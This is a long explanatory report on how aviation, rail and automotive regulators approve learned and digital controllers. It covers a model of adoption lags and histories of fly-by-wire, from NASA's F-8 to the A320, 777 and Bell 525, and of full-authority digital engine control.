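# How long safety-critical industries take to adopt learned controllers

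## Learned controllers, safety approval and the stages of adoption

A learned controller is a neural network or similar trained model whose output steers a machine. Engineers have flown such controllers in research aircraft, and some cars on public roads now depend on them. Regulators responsible for passenger safety have moved more slowly. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) wrote in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft still contained no AI components, not even in their entertainment systems.

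How soon that will change is two questions: when a regulator will first approve a learned controller for a task in which its failure could kill someone, and when such controllers will be common. The date of the first approval is a poor guide to how soon they will be common.

Both answers are measured in years, and the second usually in decades. Part of the delay comes from the rules. Holloway's NASA paper *Making the Implicit Explicit* recounts that the committee that last revised DO-178, the aviation industry's main software standard, met from March 2005 to November 2011, even though it only had to update the previous edition. Each applicant then needs years to build, test and document a design. An airliner also often flies for 25 years, and a metro train may run for 30 or 40, so even a technology that every buyer wants can spread only as operators replace their old machines.

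### From a feedback loop to a learned controller

Cruise control in a car is about the simplest example of a controller. A sensor measures the car's speed, *v*. A computer subtracts it from the speed the driver has set and multiplies the difference by a fixed number, the gain *K*:

throttle change = *K* × (*v*_set − *v*)

If the set speed is 100 km/h, the measured speed is 96 km/h and the gain *K* is 2 percentage points of throttle per km/h, the computer opens the throttle by 8 percentage points. The car speeds up, the difference shrinks, and the computer repeats the calculation a fraction of a second later. Practical cruise controls add terms for how long the difference has lasted and how fast it is changing. Even so, an engineer can write the whole control law on one line, explain why *K* is 2 and not 20, and calculate in advance whether the speed will settle or swing back and forth.

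In a learned controller, a trained model replaces that line. The inputs may be the same two speeds or fifty sensor readings, and the output is still a throttle setting. The model computes it using thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training program rather than an engineer. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes the main training methods in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). In supervised learning, the program compares the model's outputs with labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. For cruise control, the examples might be recordings of a good driver's throttle settings. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, typically a simulator, and the program adjusts the weights according to rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones.

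Unlike a network that sorts photographs, a learned controller affects its own next input, because each command changes the state of the machine. A slightly wrong throttle setting produces a slightly unusual speed, and if the training data held few examples of that speed, the next output may be worse. The feedback loop may also correct the error, as feedback loops often do. The outcome depends on how the network and the machine behave together, so testing the network alone cannot show whether an error will grow or be corrected.

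### Four uses of a neural network

A network can also work close to a control loop without being the controller, and people who talk about "AI flying aircraft" often confuse the cases.

A neural network may advise a person. ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that warns airline pilots of a coming collision, scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the highest score. The raw table of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore compressed simplified versions of the table into neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) carries this work further. In the version for crewed aircraft, the output is an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilot follows. A wrong instruction could still send the aircraft towards the intruder. The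 version for uncrewed aircraft adds turns to left and right. If its output goes straight to an autopilot, the network is a learned controller.

A network can also supply measurements to a conventional controller. For example, it may estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline from a camera image, and a hand-written autopilot law then uses that measurement to compute the steering command. The network here replaces a sensor, and engineers can often check its measurement against another source, such as satellite navigation, which is harder to do with a command. A model that picks a path or a speed for a conventional loop to follow is a borderline case, but it counts as a learned controller because its output directly shapes the command.

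When a network commands the actuators directly, the designers normally freeze its weights before approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, calls this "learned AI" in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The maker may collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. This makes frequent updates expensive, so machine learning loses some of the appeal it has in other industries.

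The FAA's other category, "learning AI", covers systems that keep changing their own weights in service. Each change creates a new version, so nobody can examine them all, and the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and thinks it may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification. Applications for approval in the near future will almost certainly be for systems with frozen weights.

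European guidance instead sorts applications by how much authority the system has. In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists four levels. At level 0 the system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, who decides and acts. At level 2 it can act automatically while a person oversees it, and at level 3 it works with little or no human intervention in real time. A frozen network that holds an aircraft's course would therefore belong to level 2 with a pilot supervising it and to level 3 without one, although the American scheme would put it in the same category either way. EASA (2026) first offered guidance for level 3, and for reinforcement learning, in a draft it opened for comment in June 2026.

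### How aircraft, trains and cars gain approval

Approval is a regulator's or assessor's formal acceptance that a product is safe enough to use. In aviation it is usually called certification. An American aircraft maker seeks a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the manufacturing. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work into seven phases, from the first briefings to permission for mass production. In the second phase, the FAA sets the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must meet, and issues special conditions for novel features. The applicant then sets out which tests and analyses will show compliance with each regulation. A new technology can stall at this point, long before flight testing, if nobody has yet agreed on suitable tests for it.

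The FAA issues type certificates for products, which its *Original Design Approval Process* defines as aircraft, engines and propellers. A control computer is not a product in this sense, so it is approved either as part of the aircraft or engine it serves or through a supplemental type certificate. According to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, that certificate approves both a modification to an existing design and the modification's effect on that design. This route is attractive to a small firm selling a learned controller because the firm need not wait for a new aircraft design, though the FAA may still put a complex modification through the full process.

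The amount of evidence needed for approval depends on how serious a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure kills more than one person, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, and its permitted rate is so low that test flights alone cannot confirm it. Exhaustive testing of complex systems is also impossible or impractical, so the FAA accepts careful development as part of the evidence and expects more care where the consequences are worse. Design assurance levels set how much care is expected, from A for functions whose failure would be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would have no effect on safety.

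The level depends on a system's function rather than its technology. Luettig and colleagues built a small neural network that lets an aircraft's computers identify plugged-in lamps by their electrical behaviour. The system falls under level D for cabin lighting but level A for emergency lighting, which passengers need to find their way out.

Applicants usually seek software approval through DO-178C, the current edition of the standard. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows applicants to propose another means of compliance, but those who choose DO-178C must meet every objective for the assigned level. Holloway counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and none at level E. They include checking that the detailed requirements agree with those of the whole system and that the tests exercise every statement in the code.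 Holloway also identifies an unstated assumption in the standard that if the safety engineers have got the requirements right, software that correctly implements them will not make the aircraft unsafe. A neural network fits this scheme badly because its weights do not trace back to written requirements.

Machine learning is hard to get approved at the upper levels for now. EASA wrote in 2024 that it would initially accept no machine learning components at levels A or B, though it expects to revisit this limit as it gains experience. An airliner's primary flight controls are level A. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted machine learning into the usual assurance process only up to level C, and only for selected applications such as reading runway signs. The FAA wants to gain experience at the lowest levels first, and notes that level D may be appropriate for a system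 on a small uncrewed aircraft even if its failure could lead to loss of control. Regulators could therefore give their first approval to a system on a small drone, long before they approve anything comparable for an airliner.

Railways rely more on a written argument. The supplier of a train control system prepares a safety case, which Holloway describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. One claim might be that no train can leave a platform with a door open. The supplier would support it with the design of the door circuit and its test records, and would state the assumptions behind it. An independent assessor looks for gaps in the case before the safety authority decides whether trains may run. European suppliers commonly prepare separate cases for the equipment, for a general type of use and for the particular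 line. The supplier can reuse the equipment case on another line, but still has to argue that the new line, with its own tunnels and platforms, is safe.

In the European Union, a national authority must grant type approval before a car model goes on sale. A test organisation checks samples against detailed regulations, and approval in one country holds throughout the Union. If the regulations don't allow a new function, the maker needs an exemption or has to wait for new regulations. In the United States, the maker certifies its own cars against the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve cars in advance, but it can investigate them afterwards and order a recall. If no federal standard covers a driving software product, the maker can sell it without federal approval, although some states require permits for cars with no driver. Many American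 car functions therefore have no date of first approval, so their history has to start from the first sale.

Approval usually covers only certain conditions, such as weather, speed and place, which together make up the system's operating domain. A lane-keeping system, for example, might be approved only for dry motorways below 60 km/h. EASA expects evidence of safe performance across the whole domain that the applicant declares. A maker can get its first approval sooner by requesting a narrow domain, so a "first" is much less informative unless the operating domain is stated with it.

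### Measuring adoption

A technology spreads through an industry in five stages: first demonstration, first approval, first service, 50% new-product share, and 50% fleet share. New-product share is the fraction of products now being built that have the technology, and fleet share is the fraction of all products in use that have it. An adoption lag is the number of years between two of these stages.

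In a hypothetical example, airlines fly 1,200 regional aircraft, factories build 50 a year, and each aircraft retires after 24 years. An engine controller for these aircraft enters service in year 14. The share of new aircraft built with it then rises steadily, reaching half in year 22 and 100% in year 30.

| Stage | Year | Years since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 0 | – |
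| First approval | 12 | 12 |
| First service | 14 | 2 |
| Half of new aircraft | 22 | 8 |
| Half of the fleet | 34 | 12 |

The last date, year 34, follows from the others. Between years 14 and 30, half of new aircraft have the controller, on average, so the factories deliver 16 × 25 = 400 aircraft with it. Half of the fleet is 600 aircraft, and the remaining 200 take four more years at 50 a year.

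The supplier can truthfully say that its controller took two years to go from approval to service, but the same device took 34 years to go from first demonstration to use in half of the fleet. The adoption rate also depends on which aircraft are counted. In year 22, half of new aircraft have the controller, but only 100 of the 1,200 in use do, or one in twelve.

Even if a law had required the controller in every new aircraft from year 14, its share of the fleet would still have taken twelve years to reach half, because the factories need twelve years to build 600 aircraft. Airlines could shorten that time by fitting the controller to older aircraft or retiring them early, and a growing fleet would also shorten it.

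## Fly-by-wire: from research aircraft to airliners

Fly-by-wire gives real dates for the stages in that example. In older aircraft, the pilot's stick moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail through cables or rods, usually with hydraulic help. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which calculates how far each surface should move and commands an actuator to move it. Engineers write the control laws by hand, so this is not a learned controller. Regulators still faced a similar problem, because they had to decide whether to let software that nobody could test exhaustively perform a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The first research flight with digital fly-by-wire took place in 1972, and the first airliner to use it entered service 16 years later, in 1988.

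### Analogue forerunners

Designers wanted fly-by-wire partly because it would let them build unstable aircraft. On a conventional aircraft the centre of gravity lies ahead of the centre of lift, so the nose tends to drop and the tail has to push down to hold it up. *Computers Take Flight*, Tomayko's (2000) history of NASA's fly-by-wire programme, explains that if designers move the centre of gravity behind the centre of lift, the tail can push up and both tail and wings can be smaller, but the aircraft needs constant corrections that a pilot is too slow to make. Boeing estimated that converting its KC-135 tanker to this kind of design would make the airframe 25% lighter with no loss of payload.

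The first systems were analogue, with circuits that represented the control law's equations as voltages. The Avro Arrow, a Canadian interceptor, flew with a two-channel analogue system in March 1958. Its designers wanted to correct an instability in yaw without fitting a much larger fin. They also had to add springs to the stick, because pilots could no longer feel the control surfaces through it. Canada cancelled the aircraft in 1959. Concorde, which first flew in 1969, also carried the pilots' commands electrically, with a mechanical linkage in reserve. Airlines began carrying passengers on it in 1976, 12 years before the A320 entered service.

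The US Air Force tried analogue systems on a B-47 bomber and then on an F-4 fighter. It left the F-4's mechanical controls in place, and on the first flight the pilot took off using them and switched to the electronic system in the air.

To change an analogue control law, an engineer has to rearrange the circuits. A digital computer needs only new software, but according to Tomayko, half of software changes introduce a new defect.

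### NASA's F-8

The engineers at NASA's Flight Research Center in California at first preferred analogue computers, which they knew from an earlier project. They switched to digital partly to avoid competing with the Air Force, but then could not find a suitable computer. When they took the problem to Neil Armstrong, who was then running aeronautics research at NASA headquarters, he told them he had just gone to the moon with one. The Draper Laboratory, which had designed the Apollo guidance computer, adapted it for the project, and the US Navy supplied retired F-8 fighters. The project started with $1 million for its first year and cost $12 million in total.

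The Apollo computer never failed in 1,400 hours of space flight, and Tomayko gives its demonstrated reliability as 99.9%. Draper had achieved this with a single computer by testing every component at each stage of manufacture. Such testing was too expensive for an airliner, and the resulting reliability was still far below what an airliner needs. NASA eventually wanted to demonstrate 99.9999999%.

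The team removed the F-8's mechanical controls because keeping them would have let the engineers avoid the hardest problems. If the Apollo computer failed, three analogue channels would take over. Gary Krier, the project pilot, spent more than 200 hours in a simulator built from an F-8 airframe with the same hardware and software. He made the first flight on 25 May 1972.

A fault in April 1973 shows the kind of error the team had to look for. After a landing, the ailerons moved on their own to a position that would have rolled the aircraft in flight. For that flight, the engineers had disabled an integrator, a part of the roll program that adds up errors over time, but not the logic that limited its output. That logic produced a roll command that persisted after the pilot centred the stick. The analysis took nearly three weeks. Krier flew the aircraft again three hours after the fault appeared,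 before anyone knew the cause.

According to NASA's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire Aircraft* (2002), the pilots never needed the analogue backup in this phase. Tomayko records one automatic switch to it, just as the wheels touched the runway, but the cause was low hydraulic pressure, not a computer failure.

In the second phase, the team replaced the Apollo machine with three IBM AP-101 computers, the model that NASA also chose for the Space Shuttle. The engineers had planned to fly this version in 1974 but did not fly it until August 1976, after rebuilding almost everything inside the aircraft and spending nearly a year verifying the software. The new computers also broke down, and after a failure in September 1977 the F-8 stayed on the ground for two months while IBM repaired enough of them to provide spares.

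Verification made changes to the onboard software slow and expensive. Draper charged $100 to $300 per word of program and took at least two weeks. Experimental software ran on a ground computer linked to the aircraft by radio. It needed much less testing, so the team could change it within a day for $10 to $20 per word.

The programme ended in 1985. NASA counts 210 flights, the last on 2 April, while Tomayko counts 211 and dates the last to 16 December.

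Some ideas worked on the F-8 without being widely adopted. In one experiment, software compared readings from different kinds of sensor to find out which had failed, so that an aircraft would need only two of each kind instead of three. It once detected a failure 24 seconds before the main system did. By 2000, operational aircraft made little use of the method. Tomayko says this is because engineers take comfort in a third physical sensor, and because the software had only ever run as an observer, without supplying the data that the F-8 flew on. In 1978, Krier made seven flights to test another idea, control laws that adjusted themselves to flight conditions.

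### Redundant channels and dissimilar software

A single digital computer cannot meet an airliner's reliability target, so designers use several and compare their outputs. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in lectures in 1952 how a majority vote among unreliable components can make a reliable whole. Suppose that each of three computers fails with probability *p* in an hour, that the failures are independent, and that the system survives as long as two computers agree. The probability that at least two fail is

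3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is one in 10,000, the system fails with a probability of about three in 100 million.

If all three computers run the same program, their failures are not independent, because a software error can stop them all at once. If one failure in a thousand is of this kind, the probability that a shared error causes the system to fail is one in 10 million per hour, more than three times the probability that separate failures do. Adding a fourth or fifth identical computer would not reduce the risk from shared errors.

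For this reason the Shuttle carried a fifth computer with separate, much simpler software that could do little except bring the crew home. The F-8 team tested a cheaper version of the idea in 1984 and 1985. A simple device monitored the three main computers, and if all three raised alarms close together, it switched them to a basic control program already in their memories. The engineers caused failures on purpose, and the computers switched to the basic program 22 times over six flights.

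Airbus went further in the A320. Its pitch and roll controls use two separate computer systems, one for the elevators and ailerons and the other for the elevators and spoilers (panels on top of the wing), so a pilot can still roll the aircraft with the spoilers if the aileron computers fail. Different manufacturers built the two systems. The first contains two kinds of computer, which teams in Paris and Toulouse designed without contacting each other, and the programmers used several languages. The rudder kept a mechanical connection.

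Tomayko reports a claimed failure rate for this arrangement of about one in 10 trillion operations. That figure depends on how independently the separate designs fail. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 separately written versions of one program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Dissimilar software reduces the risk of a shared error, but engineers can't calculate the combined failure rate by simply multiplying the individual rates.

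Boeing's 777 has three channels with three different processors in each, from AMD, Motorola and Intel. The makers soon wanted to stop producing these processors, so Boeing had to choose between stockpiling old chips and moving the software to new ones, which would have meant certifying it again.

John Rushby, a computer scientist who specialised in software reliability, remained unconvinced. In a 1993 report to the FAA, which Tomayko quotes, he wrote that he did not believe anyone could show that complex software fails only about once in a billion hours. He thought airliners should probably keep "stout cables" between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. By then the A320 had been in service for five years. Rushby's objection concerned what anyone could prove in advance, so the aircraft's record did not refute it. Regulators had accepted redundancy, dissimilar design and disciplined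 development in place of such a proof.

### Lightning and pilot-induced oscillation

A lightning strike might disturb every electrical channel at once, which would make redundancy useless. General Electric tested this on the F-8 by sending pulses into the airframe that were shaped like a lightning strike but had far less current. It scaled the measured effects up to full strength and concluded that lightning would do some damage but would not disable the control system. The FAA had been worried about this risk, and NASA briefed the agency in detail after further tests in late 1977.

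Pilot-induced oscillation was harder to eliminate. It can begin when a control system takes too long to respond. The pilot moves the stick, sees nothing happen and moves it further. Both commands then take effect and the aircraft overshoots. The pilot's correction is also delayed, so the aircraft overshoots the other way. Krier experienced a roll oscillation on an early F-8 flight when he tried to fly in formation. A later analysis found a delay of 280 milliseconds between stick and aircraft, and the digital system accounted for 105 of them. Tomayko cites a 1995 interview in which Duane McRuer, an aeronautical engineer, said that no fly-by-wire system had got through its early tests without such oscillations.

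In October 1977, the prototype Shuttle *Enterprise* began to pitch and roll as it touched down on its fifth free flight. Thousands of hours in simulators had not revealed the problem, because it tends to appear only when a pilot is making rapid, precise corrections, as in a real landing. The Shuttle managers asked the F-8 team for help, and in April 1978 its pilots flew dozens of high-speed approaches with artificial delays in the controls. On one approach, the F-8 nearly struck the runway nose first. The engineers used the results to develop a filter to suppress the oscillation, and NASA added it to the Shuttle's software before the first launch.

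### Approving the A320 and the 777

Military designers quickly adopted fly-by-wire. The F-16 fighter used an analogue system from the start, and its designers had its side-mounted stick tested on the F-8 first. Tomayko writes that within ten years of Krier's first flight, all new military aircraft designs had digital controls.

Airliners also had to satisfy civil regulators, who knew little about digital control. Calvin Jarvis, the F-8's project manager, noted around the end of 1977 that of the FAA's 50 test pilots, about 30 knew anything about digital systems and about ten could read a block diagram. He suspected that outdated requirements and a lack of training were holding back advanced designs. NASA tried to help by holding a conference with the FAA on certifying flight software in 1976 and running workshops for manufacturers with Draper in 1978. Conference participants advised the FAA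 to certify the functions a system performs rather than the software itself. By mid-1978, NASA and Draper could report only eight input and output errors in a billion operations, and none of the software defects they had found in post-flight analyses had caused trouble in the air.

The A320 first flew in February 1987. European authorities approved it a year later, and it entered service in April 1988. The existing rules were written for aircraft that pilots feel through the controls. They required, for example, that the force on the stick change as the aircraft slows down, which warns the pilot of a stall. The A320's computers hold the flight path steady whatever the speed, so the stick gives no such warning. Instead, the computers prevent the pilot from pulling the nose up far enough to stall. Regulators therefore wrote special conditions for the aircraft, covering the sidesticks, the limits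 that the computers enforce, and protection against lightning and strong radio signals.

The same issue still comes up. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Special Conditions For Skyryse Fly-By-Wire R66* that the FAA wants pilots of a light helicopter converted to fly-by-wire to stay aware of its control limits without mechanical feedback.

Boeing's 777 flew in 1994 and entered service in 1995, seven years after the A320.

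### The early A320 accidents

Four crashes in the A320's first six years started a public dispute over automation. On 26 June 1988, an Air France crew flew an A320 low and slowly over the airfield at Habsheim in eastern France during an air show, with 130 passengers on board. The aircraft sank into trees beyond the runway, and three people died. French investigators found that the crew had flown too low, let the speed fall with the engines idling, and applied power too late. The captain blamed the engines' response and disputed the flight recorder data, but a French court convicted him.

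In February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. Investigators found that the automatic thrust had been in a mode that kept the engines at idle, and that the pilots had not noticed the falling speed in time. In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but they thought it likely that the crew had entered "33" to mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where that entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The display looked much the same in both modes, and Airbus later changed it.

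The fourth accident, at Warsaw in September 1993, came closest to being caused by a software fault. A Lufthansa A320 landed fast on a wet runway, touching down first on one side. The computers were programmed to block the spoilers and reverse thrust until sensors showed the aircraft firmly on the ground, which took about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had met its requirements, which did not allow for such a landing. Holloway identified this weakness in DO-178, which assumes that the safety engineers got the requirements right.

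The investigators did not attribute any of the four crashes to a failed flight control computer. The critics still had a reasonable argument, because the design of the automation contributed to the accidents at Strasbourg and Warsaw. Airbus changed displays, procedures and some of the logic, but it kept fly-by-wire and used it in every later model. The accidents had no visible effect on how fast the technology spread.

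### How far fly-by-wire has spread

Airbus and Boeing deliveries give a good estimate of the share of new airliners with fly-by-wire, excluding regional aircraft. In 2003, Airbus delivered 305 airliners and Boeing 281. Nearly all of the Airbus aircraft and the 39 Boeing 777s had fly-by-wire, about 57% of the total. The share was 62% in 2018 and 75% in 2024, but a strike and production limits cut Boeing's output of 737s in 2024.

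Fly-by-wire aircraft would have reached half of the fleet in 2017 or 2018 if their share of production had risen steadily from zero in 1988 to half in 2003 and been 60% after that, with constant total output and each aircraft flying for 25 years. Under these assumptions, half of the fleet is 12.5 years of production. Fly-by-wire aircraft account for 3.75 years of production by 2003, and the remaining 8.75 take another 14.6 years at 60%. Output actually grew, so newer aircraft made up more of the fleet and the date was probably a few years earlier.

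| Stage | Year | Years since the F-8's first flight |
|---|---|---|
| F-8 digital flight | 1972 | 0 |
| A320 approval and first service | 1988 | 16 |
| 777 approval and first service | 1995 | 23 |
| Half of new Airbus and Boeing aircraft | by 2003 | 31 |
| First business jet approved (Dassault Falcon 7X) | 2007 | 35 |
| Half of the Airbus and Boeing fleet | about 2015–2018 (estimate) | 43–46 |

The 16-year lag also depends on the starting point. The A320 came 30 years after the Avro Arrow, but only 12 years after the first flight with three digital computers, the arrangement most like an airliner's.

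### Why older airliners kept their cables

According to a NASA article on the programme's legacy, new aircraft from both Airbus and Boeing use fly-by-wire. This is true of new designs, but Boeing's 737 MAX, the current version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, still has cables running from the pilots' controls to the hydraulic units that move the elevators and ailerons.

Replacing the 737's existing controls with fly-by-wire would bring Boeing little. Much of the possible weight saving comes from smaller tails and wings, which require a new airframe. Tomayko writes that early F-18 fighters, which had digital fly-by-wire on a stable airframe, gained only limited benefits from it. The change would also be expensive, because Boeing would have to certify the new controls and airlines would have to train pilots to fly two kinds of 737. Even NASA avoided such costs. It considered using a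 small transport aircraft for the second phase of its programme, but kept the F-8 after finding that the FAA paperwork and testing alone would cost about a million dollars, as much as the project's entire first-year budget.

The launch dates of new airliners help explain when Airbus and Boeing adopted fly-by-wire. Airbus launched the A320 in 1984 as a newcomer that needed to set its plane apart from the 737. Boeing did not launch another all-new airliner after the 757 and 767 until 1990, when it launched the 777 with fly-by-wire. Weight savings made the technology attractive, and military aircraft supplied experience and confidence, but these explain the timing less well. Engineers had known about the weight savings since the early 1970s, and Boeing flew a military transport prototype with a digital stability system in 1976 before giving the 757 and 767 conventional controls. Both companies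 could learn from military aircraft, yet Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner entered service seven years after Airbus's. With only two companies the evidence is thin, but it suggests manufacturers that leave a technology out of one new design may have to wait a decade for the next.

### Civil helicopters and the Bell 525

A new design can still take a long time to win approval. Bell announced the 525, a helicopter for up to 19 passengers, in 2012. One of its managers told Air International that Bell chose fly-by-wire and a completely new design after customers asked for safety, reliability and crew comfort. The 525 first flew in 2015. In August 2026, Australian Flying's *Relentless out in the cold as certification nears* (2026) described it as still awaiting approval and expected to be the first commercial helicopter with fly-by-wire. By then, 11 years had passed since its first flight, compared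 with one year between the A320's first flight and its approval.

In July 2016 a Bell 525 helicopter broke up on a test flight and both pilots died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a vibration had built up in the airframe, partly because it shook the pilot's hand on the control lever, which fed the vibration back into the controls. The control laws had no protection against this feedback. NASA had met similar oscillations four decades earlier on the F-8, an aircraft with very different dynamics.

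Bell's expected certification date for the 525 kept slipping. When flight testing resumed in 2017, the company expected approval in 2018 (Flying, *Bell Helicopter Resumes 525 Relentless Flight Test Program*). By 2019 the date was 2020 (Huber, 2019, *Fourth Bell 525 in Flight Test, Aircraft On Production Line*). In September 2020 Bell still had to finish its own testing, which it hoped to do within about a year (Gordon, 2020, *Bell aims to complete 525 Relentless tests ‘sometime in the upcoming year’*). In 2024 the chief executive expected certification by the end of that year (Johnson, 2024, *Bell CEO ‘very comfortable’ that 525 Relentless will be certified this year*). In 2026 the target was the end of 2026 (AIN, 2026, *Bell Textron Relentlessly Pursuing FAA Certification for 525*).

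The last steps were largely about the control system. Johnson (2026), in *Bell has ‘never been closer’ to 525 certification*, reports that Bell had finished the required flight testing by March 2026, after more than 3,000 hours in the air. Bell still had to show in a ground laboratory that the helicopter could land safely after an unexpected system failure, and to test the final version of the software. The FAA had begun trials in that laboratory by July, according to Aviation Week's *Bell Says FAA Commences 525 System Integration Lab Trials*. Another 150 hours of reliability flying was to follow the laboratory tests. The FAA had already certified the engine in March 2019, according to GE Aerospace's *GE Aviation’s CT7-2F1 engine receives FAA certification* (2019).

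The small market is another reason civil helicopters came so late to fly-by-wire. Bell delivered 169 helicopters of all types in 2025, while Airbus builds several hundred A320-family aircraft each year, so a helicopter maker has far fewer sales over which to spread the cost of certifying a new control system. The 525's only publicly declared customer, the Norwegian energy company Equinor, has agreed to take ten. FlightGlobal expects European approval to take at least a year longer than the FAA's, which would put Equinor's first delivery in 2028 at the earliest.

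## Digital engine control: from supervised units to full authority

In late 1984, airlines began flying the Boeing 757 with Pratt & Whitney's PW2037 engine. A computer set the engine's thrust, with no mechanical backup. Engineers call such a system full authority digital engine control, or FADEC. The first fly-by-wire airliner came more than three years later. Engineers write a FADEC's control laws by hand, as they do for fly-by-wire.

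FADEC went from first flight to airline service in eight or nine years, about half the time fly-by-wire took. One reason, and the one usually given, is that an airliner can keep flying after losing an engine. It probably mattered as much that a manufacturer can put a new engine on an old airframe.

### What an engine control does

The pilot requests thrust with a lever, and the control meters the fuel to produce it. No sensor can measure thrust in flight. *Aircraft Turbine Engine Control Research at NASA Glenn Research Center* (Garg, 2013) explains that the control therefore regulates a substitute, such as the speed of the fan at the front of the engine. A given lever position has to produce predictable thrust at sea level and at 50,000 feet, whether the engine is new or worn.

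Most of the difficulty lies in keeping fuel flow within limits. If it rises too fast, the compressor can stall, and the air may even reverse direction and wreck the engine. If it falls too fast, the flame goes out. In the modern control law that Garg describes, the computer calculates a fuel flow from the gap between the commanded and measured fan speeds. It takes the lower of that figure and an acceleration limit, then the higher of the result and a deceleration limit. Suppose the pilot pushes the lever forward and the computer calculates a flow of 3,000 kg an hour from the fan speeds, while the acceleration limit is 2,400 and the deceleration limit is 900. The computer commands 2,400. As the engine speeds up, the acceleration limit rises, and the computer repeats the calculation until the fan reaches its target speed.

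Hydromechanical controls did similar arithmetic with cams, springs, bellows and fuel pressure. *Aircraft turbine engine control systems development* (Lutambo, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes a spinning governor that sensed engine speed by centrifugal force and a three-dimensional cam whose notched surface held the fuel schedule. Engineers found it hard to fine-tune a schedule cut into metal. The large engines of the 1970s also had more variables to control and needed more accurate thrust calculations. According to Garg, the mechanical units were becoming too big, heavy and expensive.

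### Electronic controls before the microprocessor

The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (1993) states that the first gas turbines had full-authority electronic controls built with vacuum tubes, as did early engines on the B-52 bomber. Hydromechanical controls replaced the electronic ones because they were more reliable.

An analogue system did better on the Bristol Britannia, a four-engined turboprop airliner. Young (1983), in *Advanced propulsion controls*, reports that the full-authority control on its Proteus engines had run for seven million hours since 1957, with four in-flight shutdowns per million engine hours. It used magnetic amplifiers, a technology older than the transistor. Even so, the Proteus and Concorde's Olympus were the only engines in civil operation with full-authority electronic controls in 1983.

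Interest in digital computers for engine control began in the 1960s. Eccles (1967), in *The Use of a Digital Computer for On-Line Control*, thought it particularly important that an aircraft usually has several identical engines and that the control has to keep pace with changes to the engine during its development. In 1968 Rolls-Royce and the computer maker Elliott Automation, working with a British government laboratory, ran a digital control for several hundred hours on an Olympus engine.

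When the British supplier Lucas surveyed the first microprocessors in 1972, it found none built to the military specification that engine controls needed, according to AGARD's *Microcomputer Applications in Power and Propulsion Systems* (1981), a set of lectures from NATO's aerospace research group. That specification covers temperatures from −55°C to 125°C. Engineers also sometimes preferred hydromechanical controls on merit. In Hamilton Standard's *Advanced Control System for Application to Small Free-Turbine Engines*, a study for the US Army, engineers scored the rival technologies for production in the mid-1970s. They chose a hydromechanical control for the core of the engine and an electronic one for the speed of the power turbine.

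### Flight tests and laboratory trials

The first digital system to control both an engine and its air inlet flew on an F-111E bomber. *Propulsion Control Technology* (Beattie, 1983) dates the flights to 1975, while *Propulsion Flight Research at NASA Dryden From 1967 to 1997* (Burcham, Ray and colleagues, 1998) dates them to 1976. The computer had full authority over the engine and sat in a cooled weapons bay. It could run either a digital copy of the old hydromechanical control law or a new law. The copy allowed engineers to test the computer without also testing a new control law.

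The US Navy funded a control unit that could survive on the engine. *Full Authority Digital Electronic Control Turbofan Engine Demonstration* (Vizzini, Lenox and Miller, 1980) reports more than 7,000 hours of electronic control operation. The engine-mounted unit accounted for about 1,100 of those hours, only 68 of them on an engine. It had no hardware malfunction in those 68 hours, but that is far too short a run to establish a failure rate of a few per million hours.

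Pratt & Whitney produced better evidence with a control for the F100, the engine of the F-15 and F-16 fighters. Putnam's *Digital Electronic Engine Control History* describes a laboratory test in which six units, cooled by hot fuel, ran in a vacuum chamber under random vibration. They completed 50,000 hours of simulated use and failed 36 times, or once every 1,390 hours on average. As the test exposed weak components, the engineers replaced them in the flight units.

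The software also had a fault that Pratt & Whitney's original checks missed. Those checks did not include a real-time simulation in which the control and a model of the engine responded to each other. NASA had assigned an engineer with experience of digital flight controls to review the system. He asked for such a simulation, and it exposed the fault.

NASA flew the digital engine control on an F-15 from 1981 to 1983. At high altitude with the afterburner lit, the exhaust nozzle became unstable, which caused stalls and put the afterburner out. Burcham and colleagues write that neither simulations nor altitude-chamber tests had predicted this, and that engineers fixed it by changing the control. The Air Force estimated that the NASA flights brought the system into use a year and a half sooner.

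### Supervisory units on airliners

The first digital engine controls that airlines used in large numbers had limited authority. General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce won approval for these "supervisory" units in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The FAA puts their authority at less than 50% of thrust, and they did not control engine starting. On Pratt & Whitney's JT9D-7R4, the computer only trimmed the settings of a conventional hydromechanical control. That engine entered service on the Boeing 767 in 1982 and the Airbus A310 in 1983.

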